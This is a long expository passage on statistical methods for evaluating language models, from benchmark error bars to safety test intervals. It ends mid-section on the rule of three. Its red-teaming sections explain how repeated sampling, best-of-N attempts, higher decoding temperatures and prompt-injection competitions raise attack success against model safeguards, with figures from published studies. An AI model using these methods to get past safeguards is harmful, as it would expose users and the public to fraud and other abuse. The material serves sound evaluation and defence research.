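Most current advice on error bars for language models goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who adapted methods that other sciences had used for decades. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Let x be the model's average score on a question over endlessly many runs, and let σ² be the variance of its score on that question from run to run. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the overall score is

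[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where E(σ²) is the average of σ² over the questions. Var(x) is the between-question part, which reflects how much harder some questions are than others. E(σ²) is the within-question part, which reflects the model's inconsistency. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and only E(σ²)/(nK) remains.

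Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. For a benchmark of 200 questions, this gives the following standard errors in percentage points:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

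The standard error for benchmark accuracy approaches zero with more runs, while the standard error for generalized accuracy stays at or above 2.0 points unless questions are added. With a total of 800 answers, asking 800 different questions once gives a standard error of 1.8 points for generalized accuracy, compared with 2.5 points for asking 200 questions four times. But repeating runs often takes less work than writing 600 more good questions.

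The table also shows that the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), suits generalized accuracy but gives too large a standard error for benchmark accuracy, 3.5 points instead of 2.9. Counting every answer as a separate question is a more dangerous mistake. Ten runs of a 200-question benchmark produce 2,000 answers, and the formula with n = 2,000 gives a standard error of 1.1 points. For the model that always gives the same answers, the correct figure for generalized accuracy is still 3.5 points.

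Evaluators sometimes try to remove the within-question part by lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this because it changes the model being tested. Suppose a chatbot can either comply or refuse, and complies with each harmful request 10 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero it always picks the likelier option, so it refuses every request and gets a perfect score. For multiple-choice tests that involve no reasoning, Miller prefers to use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes the run-to-run noise without changing the model.

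Tests differ in how much results vary between runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST compares two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, on which models scored about 83 percent on average. One group asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Repeated runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and additional questions would help more with the tables.

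Evaluators can also use a statistical model to estimate run-to-run behaviour from few runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of distributions to the success rates of one fixed system across tasks. With 5 runs per task, its estimates tracked a reference based on 80. Like extra runs, this method improves estimates only for the tasks in the benchmark.

### Questions that come in groups

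Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or the same question in several languages. Like paraphrased prompts, such questions are not independent. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. The calculation starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds

(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs of different questions in the same group,

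where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two questions' scores, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. A pair contributes a positive amount if both scores lie on the same side of the average, and a negative amount otherwise. If the scores within groups are unrelated, these amounts roughly cancel.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors:

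| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. MGSM has m = 10 versions of each problem, so its design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 1 + 9ρ. A design effect of 2,500/700, or about 3.6, implies a correlation ρ between versions of about 0.28.

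This correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two. One was GSM-Symbolic, which consists of school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer thousands of these problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for sets that used 100 different templates and 9.2 points for sets that used ten variants of each of ten templates. Nominal 95 percent intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 99 percent of the time for the 100-template sets but only 51 percent of the time for the ten-template sets.

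The correlation within templates was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 and reduces the effective sample size of the concentrated sets to 13. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation within a repository was only 0.037. Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

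Clustered methods estimate the correlation from the test itself, so they need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu built intervals by resampling whole groups, coverage fell to 85 percent with ten templates, 53 percent with two repositories and zero with one. A test that draws all its tasks from one repository contains no information about how repositories differ, so evaluators have to estimate the correlation from other data. Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench to predict the spread of a typical new system's scores to within about 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

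The design effect is an approximation, and on GSM-Symbolic it underpredicted the growth in spread by up to 21 percent. The varied sets there used up a large share of a limited pool of templates, so their scores differed unusually little from one another. Still, multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect raised their coverage on concentrated sets to at least 93 percent. The same correction failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the corrected intervals covered the true value only 76 percent of the time. Safety tests that count a prompt as a failure if any of several responses is harmful use the same form of score, so the correction may fail for them too.

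All of this concerns generalized accuracy. If the goal is to measure accuracy only on a particular benchmark's questions, the test already includes every group, so the only remaining error is variation between runs.

### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 test

Several responses to the same prompt also form a group. The test in the 2023 model card for Claude 2 used five responses to each of 328 prompts, and 4 prompts failed. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. This interval supports a claim about the share of prompts of this kind that will produce a harmful response.

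A claim about the share of prompts that draw a harmful response needs to state the number of attempts per prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful response 10 percent of the time, five attempts have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one, and fifty have a chance of more than 99 percent. Two developers who test identical models on identical prompts can therefore report very different shares if one of them samples more responses per prompt.

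If the trial unit is the response, the count of harmful responses is missing, and readers can only put bounds on it. Assuming that a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives the lowest possible rate, though it seems the obvious calculation. Even with the full count, the 1,640 responses would not be independent. Kaur points out that, according to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it, far above the average rate.

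### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models that answer the same questions usually find the same ones difficult. Miller uses this to make comparisons more precise. If the two scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and their question-by-question results have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

The last term is zero for models tested on separate questions. When r is positive, as Miller expects even for unrelated models, using the same questions reduces the error without any extra testing.

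Suppose an evaluator sends the same 400 fraud prompts to a chatbot before and after retraining. The old version responds harmfully to 20 of them and the new version to 10:

| | New version harmful | New version harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 8 | 12 |
| Old version harmless | 2 | 378 |

The harm rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a 95 percent interval of −0.1 to 5.1 points for the fall, which includes zero. Pairing the results, which have a correlation of 0.55, narrows the interval to 0.7 to 4.3 points.

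Only the 14 prompts on which the versions disagree help show which one is safer. If the versions were equally safe, each would be equally likely to do better on any of those prompts. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3 percent of the time. This calculation is exact and doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. With the overlap in this table, about 440 shared prompts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, compared with around 900 per version if the samples were separate. Readers can make paired comparisons only if developers publish results for each question, or at least the correlation, as Miller asks them to do.

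### Models of question difficulty

The methods above make no assumption about how difficulty varies from question to question. A *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM, does. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and links them to the probability p of a correct answer by

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d.

It also assumes that the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution, and analysts estimate its spread from the results. They then average p over the whole distribution, including difficulties that no benchmark question has, to get generalized accuracy. An AI model with an ability of 2 would have an 88 percent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0). If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is about 77 percent, because hard questions lower its score more than easy ones raise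 it.

NIST fitted generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the results of 22 AI models on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The GLMMs also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty.

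*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical model to repeated runs of two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. The model gives each prompt its own baseline so that repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as independent evidence.

The narrower intervals depend on the additional assumptions. The simple GLMM assumes a bell-shaped spread of difficulty, which a benchmark of 100 trivial and 100 impossible questions would clearly violate. It also assumes that a question that is hard for one AI model is hard for the others. NIST claims the gain in precision only for statistical models that are "well specified", and notes that GLMMs provide some ways to check this.

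### HiBayES and very small samples

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators often have very few results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The software fits models much like NIST's, but with Bayesian methods. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results.

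The main benefit for small samples is *partial pooling*. Suppose an agent solves 1 of 3 tasks in one area of computer security and 30 of 40 in a closely related area. Three tasks are little evidence on their own, so partial pooling would move the estimate for the first area from 33 percent towards 75 percent. This helps if the areas are similar, but if the agent has a specific weakness in the first area, pooling partly hides it.

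The prior matters most when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues discuss a hypothetical safety threshold of 25 percent, above which a model's success rate would cause concern. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and the analyst starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the true rate has a 71 percent probability of exceeding the threshold. A sceptical analyst might start with a prior that is centred on 10 percent and counts as much as ten earlier runs, which lowers the probability to 26 percent. After 30 successes in 100 runs, the two analysts would be much closer, at about 88 and 77 percent. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by saying that a stated prior is open to criticism. This is a fair defence if evaluators also report how much the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

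Some results from HiBayES differ from ordinary averages because the two methods estimate different quantities. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47 percent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is 78 percent because most of them are reasoning questions, while the overall HiBayES score is about midway between the two domain scores. The plain average is a correct measure of performance when every question counts equally, though Luettgau and colleagues say it overestimates performance. Two domains provide little evidence about how much domains vary in general, so the uncertainty in the HiBayES score depends heavily on the prior.

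The institute's researchers also analysed GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten runs per task and model. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fitted these results poorly, but a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted much better. For benchmarks like GAIA, adding tasks would usually be a better use of money than repeating the same ones.

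One of their recommendations is risky for safety claims. They regard two models as equivalent if the narrower Bayesian interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model succeeds in 5 of 10 runs and another in 650 of 1,000. If all success rates are considered equally plausible beforehand, the intervals are 23 to 77 percent and 62 to 68 percent. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, even though ten runs are too few to tell whether they differ. To support a claim of equivalence, an evaluator needs to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the interval for the difference between the models excludes anything larger.

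### Ten runs of a network attack

Ten runs of a single task involve no groups to pool and no difficulties to estimate, so simpler methods are available. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate is unsuitable for so few runs because it relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should stop using such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

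One study simulated 80,000 test results with known true success rates, using samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the usual 95 percent interval did so only 92.5 percent of the time. This interval also fails when a model succeeds in all of 10 runs or in none, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators compute by repeatedly resampling their data, and Miller's clustered standard errors also did badly on small samples.

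Miller recommended the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works when there are thousands. They argue that evaluators might as well use better methods for tests of any size, because those methods are just as easy to apply and no worse on large samples. For a single success rate, they recommend either the *Wilson interval*, a formula that remains accurate for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. The *exact* or Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, but they consider it too wide.

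Results from the UK AI Security Institute show how much is at stake in this choice. In network-attack tests in 2026, AI agents completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in one case and in 6 of 10 in another. The lower end of the exact interval for 3 of 10 is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The four methods give these 95 percent intervals, in percent:

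| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (normal approximation) | 2 to 58 | 30 to 90 |
| Wilson | 11 to 60 | 31 to 83 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 11 to 61 | 31 to 83 |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 7 to 65 | 26 to 88 |

The methods differ by a few points, but every interval is at least 49 points wide because ten runs are too few for a precise estimate with any method. For a safety claim, the exact interval's guarantee is probably worth the extra width, and Kaur asks for this interval in a template for reporting safety tests.

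The results also do not establish that the success rate doubled. Together, the two sets contain 9 successes in 20 runs, split 3 and 6. If the true rate was the same in both sets, any 9 of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones. Under that assumption, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.37 for a split at least this uneven. Bowyer and colleagues also find this test too cautious for small samples. Their Bayesian method gives a 90 percent probability that the second rate is higher, and an interval for the difference from roughly 12 percentage points lower to 60 higher.

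These figures do not conflict, because 0.37 is the chance of such an uneven split if nothing had changed, not the probability that nothing changed. A regulator who worries far more about missing an increase in attack ability than about a false alarm could reasonably act on the 90 percent. The data would not support a developer's announcement that success rates had doubled. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, each set would need about 42 runs to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

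For a plain count of successes, the exact interval is valid at any sample size, so it can be calculated even from ten runs. Publishing "7 to 65 percent" gives readers a clearer sense of the uncertainty than publishing "3 of 10" alone. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, by contrast, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based loosely on simulations. That is a sensible default for automatic software that also handles rating scales and comparisons.

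These intervals cover only random variation between runs. If all ten runs attack the same network, they can support a claim about that network, but they don't show how success varies between networks. In Miller's formula, n is 1 and K is 10. An agent could succeed every time on the test network and fail on most others, or the reverse, and only tests on more networks would reveal this.

### Whether the items measure one thing

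Both the GLMM and the single score that most benchmarks report assume that all the items measure much the same thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption for HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks hosted at Stanford, by examining whether its scores could measure one attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Four of the suite's five datasets could plausibly measure it. On three of those, models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average, so the scores could hardly distinguish between them. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67 percent. The researchers analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

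They fitted statistical models similar to the GLMM to 80 percent of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best model with a single ability typically assigned the actual outcome a probability of about 72 percent. A model with separate abilities for the three kinds of request raised this to 77 percent and did better in all five random splits. The abilities for direct requests and scenarios had a correlation of 0.79, while the ability for copyright requests had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with them.

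Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, and much less on whether it recognises the request as harmful. Without the copyright items, assuming two abilities still gave better predictions than assuming one, but by a much smaller margin.

The researchers also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after matching them on overall refusal ability. If HarmBench measured only that ability, matched models should pass each item equally often. Their pass rates differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, pass rates differed on only one item. Much of the apparent difference between the developers may therefore have come from mixing the three kinds. But matching on separate scores can also hide real differences between developers, and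 the comparison included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

The audit has other weaknesses. The 81 models are not independent, since many share a developer. Language models judged the responses, and any response rated below perfect for safety counted as a failure. Even so, the finding that one ability is not enough held up across several kinds of statistical model.

A mixed score can rank models by their average performance on these items, but it cannot show which requests a model refuses. On HarmBench, a model would score 75 percent if it passed every direct request and scenario but failed every copyright item, or if it passed every copyright item but failed a third of the others. Only the second model would often help with the dangerous requests that most readers have in mind.

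Reporting the three scores separately would show the difference, but the scores would be less precise. At a pass rate of 67 percent, the standard error is about 2.4 points for all 398 items and 4.7 points for the 99 scenarios alone. An evaluator who needs a precise score for scenarios would have to write more scenarios.

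## Red teaming and attack success rates

In *red teaming*, testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. The chatbot refuses, so the tester keeps rewording the request until the chatbot complies on the twelfth attempt, then stops. One success in 12 attempts is 8 percent, but this does not estimate how often the chatbot complies with such requests. The tester chose each new wording in response to earlier refusals and stopped because the last one worked, whereas in a random sample, the results do not affect which cases the evaluator draws.

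An *attack success rate* summarises many such searches. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it is usually the share of goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If testers pursue 50 goals and achieve 20, the rate is 40 percent, whether they needed 100 attempts or 100,000. If the 50 goals are a fair sample of some wider set, the 40 percent estimates the probability that the same kind of search would succeed on another goal from that set. The rate depends on the search as well as the chatbot, so more persistent testers would get a higher rate from the same chatbot.

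### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to define the rate they are trying to measure by writing down a *probabilistic threat model*. It has three parts, and a real test has only an approximation of each:

| Part | Example for the chatbot | What the test uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | An expert would find that the response breaks the fraud policy | An automated judge |
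| Goal distribution | The fraud requests that criminals would make | 50 requests written by the evaluator |
| Conditions of attack | No access to the model's internals, up to 100 attempts per request | The testers' actual skill, tools and time |

The evaluator also has to choose an *aggregation*, the rule that turns the results of many attempts into one result per goal. For example, a goal might count as achieved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. Together, these choices define the estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability.

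"Comparison requires valid measurement: Rethinking attack success rate comparisons in AI red teaming" sets two requirements for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. A success rate based on one attempt per goal and one based on 100 attempts per goal fail this requirement, even if both are perfectly accurate. *Measurement validity* means that each test accurately measures its own estimand. A test can fail this requirement because the judge makes mistakes, or because the requests do not represent the goals in the threat model.

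Chouldechova and colleagues found the latter problem in a 2024 comparison of attacks by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 supposedly harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. For political activities, Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying with one would clearly violate it, while complying with two others clearly would not. They considered the other seven borderline, often because the requests asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do it.

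Comparing success rates between categories can also mislead, because a higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the evaluator wrote easier requests about adult content. If both sets of requests were random samples of what users ask, the difference would reflect how the system behaves in use.

### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

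1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. But a 1 percent success rate on single attempts could also arise if 1 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case repeating them would not raise the success rate.

Most real systems probably lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The table compares the two extreme cases with a beta distribution in which α is 0.1 and β is 9.9, so that most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed fairly often. It shows the percentage of requests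 with at least one success:

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1 percent chance | Beta distribution, average 1 percent | 1 percent always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 22 | 1 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100 | 37 | 1 |

An evaluator can tell these systems apart only by attempting the same requests more than once, no matter how many requests the test includes.

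Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. One way to predict it is to put each request's observed success rate into the formula above, which treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as perfectly safe. These predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, whereas those based on the beta distribution were off by 1.7.

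The beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of success, so it always predicts that every request will succeed after enough attempts. It cannot show that some requests are safe. Feng and colleagues also warn that a fitted curve describes one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. The calculation assumes independent attempts too, so it does not cover a tester who learns from each refusal.

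The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the other method.

### The experiment on decoding settings

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that some decoding settings (temperature and similar controls on word choice) made models much more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that repeated attempts explained much of this increase. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, then added two higher temperatures.

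On Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but moved others from almost no chance of success to a small one.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, 19 always succeed and the other 81 each succeed 1.2 percent of the time. The single-response rate is 20 percent in both cases, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rises from 20 to 55 percent.

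Whether the higher temperature is more dangerous depends on how many times someone asks. The result was less clear on the smaller 7-billion-parameter chat model, where the single-response rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

### Published comparisons of unlike quantities

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their method and 31 percent for an established attack. For their own method, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the established attack, they generated one response per request. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per response has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 versions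 of each request that the established attack produced during its search.

The comparison by Chu and colleagues had a similar flaw. They gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request but tested each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent on this model, and most had scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the baseline should clearly include repeated attempts.

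Repeating requests can also produce successes at temperatures below 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition on Llama 2 at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models. None of 50 unmodified requests succeeded when the model answered each once. When it answered each 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests (50 percent). A cruder check, which counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, found at least one for all 50. One author's informal reading suggested a figure of about 42 percent.

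Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one mistake by the judge, just as they do for the model. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100. Some of the apparent successes may therefore be judging errors, and Nguyen and colleagues had not independently validated their judge.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting an attack as successful only if all k evaluations agree that it succeeded. If an attack works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9 percent, but the chance of ten successes is 0.1 percent. In the paper's tests, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points.

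Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that ordinary success rates are inflated. But a single-attempt rate can accurately estimate how often one attempt works, and someone who needs a fraudulent email needs only one. The drop also disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from inconsistent marking rather than from attacks that worked only some of the time. Their comparison of random seeds used only ten prompts.

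### What a competition's success rate measures

Public competitions attract more attackers than most laboratories could hire, but the organizers have little control over what the attackers do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate 13 models through text such as emails and web pages. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2 percent of attempts or 12.8 percent of submissions. The lower rate counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, and the higher rate covers only attempts that participants thought worth submitting.

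An earlier competition produced an even wider range of success rates, depending on how they were calculated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent. The paper's own overall rate, calculated per user session, is 12.7 percent. The rate is 100 percent for every model if it measures whether anyone ever achieved each target behaviour.

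Neither competition's rate per attempt describes a typical attacker. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence and that participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another. In the earlier competition, OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had learned a good deal, which may have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

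Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in attackers' effort could explain part of that 17-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

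Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would. But the percentages may not be an upper bound, since an average that includes beginners' failed attempts can be far below an expert's success rate.

### Whether the best attack is the relevant one

One could object that averages hardly matter for security, because real attackers also search for whatever works best and will use it. Feng and colleagues make a version of this argument, preferring success rates after many attempts because attackers can automate their attempts.

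The objection holds for determined attackers, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant for ordinary users who ask once and accept the answer. An attacker also has to recognise a success among many failures, which may be hard without expertise. In the experiment on decoding settings, though, the success rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the final judge, picked the best response.

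"The best result" is also ambiguous. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of one attack on 100 requests:

| Model | Average setting | Best single setting | At least one of the 36 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16 percent | 81 percent | 100 percent |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 percent | 52 percent | 85 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 percent | 17 percent | 43 percent |

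The last column applies to an attacker who can try all 36 settings on each request, so even the best single setting understates the risk from that attacker. Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use this column. But it allows 36 attempts per request, while the best single setting had only one. Running the best setting 36 times per request would show how much of the gap comes from the variety of settings and how much from repetition.

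The average attack success rate depends on which settings the evaluator includes. If the evaluator added 36 settings in which attacks never succeed to the original 36, the average would halve, but the model would be no safer.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also exaggerates its success rate. Suppose all 36 settings have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each is tested independently on 100 requests. The highest observed rate will typically be about 60 percent. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

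The best attack an evaluator finds may be weaker than the best attack that exists. A developer who searches for a month will usually find stronger attacks than a developer who searches for a day, so the more careful developer may report the higher success rate. Readers can't interpret the highest success rate found without knowing how much effort went into the search.

### What red teaming can establish

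A single confirmed failure refutes the claim that a system never writes fraudulent emails, even if the tester was trying to cause it, because the claim allows no exceptions. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" and exempt it from their requirements for comparing rates. The tester should record the exact system and settings, and someone should check the response against the success criteria. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because a better tester might have succeeded.

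Repeating a successful attack helps to catch recording errors and to show how often the attack works. The original success should not count towards the success rate, because the tester selected the attack for having worked. If 5 of 10 new attempts succeed, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 19 to 81 percent. If none succeed, the original finding may still be genuine, since an attack that works 1 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row.

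To compare two systems or attacks, evaluators need the same goals, success criteria and budget for both. Nguyen and colleagues show that equalizing the budget can reverse which attack scores higher. On the model Vicuna, an attack that used a fixed template succeeded on 32 percent of 50 requests with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrote each request succeeded on 64 percent with up to 25. When both could generate up to five responses per request, the template attack succeeded on 66 percent and the rewriting attack on 16 percent.

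Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, but differences of 32 and 50 points are unlikely to result from which 50 requests were chosen. They did not repeat the whole experiment, so the variation in rates between runs is unknown. The attacks had equal numbers of responses, but the rewriting attack also made extra calls to the model, so the effort was not equal. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may have lowered its success rate as much as having fewer responses did.

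Automated searches can vary from run to run. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports three runs of one search against the same undefended model, changing only the random seed. The sets of requests that the runs broke had an average correlation of 0.62. When judges graded identical responses twice, the correlation was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the search. An evaluator who wants to know which requests are vulnerable therefore needs several complete runs. If testers carry lessons from one goal to the next, results for different goals are not independent, and the whole campaign may be the right unit to count as one trial.

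Evaluators can also report a rate that applies only to a stated procedure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. They recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency" instead of a probability of unsafe behaviour. For Nguyen and colleagues' repetition test, an evaluator could report that the judge found at least one success for 25 of 50 requests, with 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8. Publishing the figures for 1, 10 and 100 responses would be better still, because readers could use the one closest to the number of attempts they expect from an attacker.

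## Clean tests, rare harms and absent capabilities

A chatbot that refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, may still have a true harm rate above zero. A chatbot that complies with 1 such request in 1,000 would pass the same test 59 percent of the time, because 0.999^520 ≈ 0.59.

### The rule of three

A clean test does rule out high harm rates. If each request independently draws a harmful response with probability p, the chance of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

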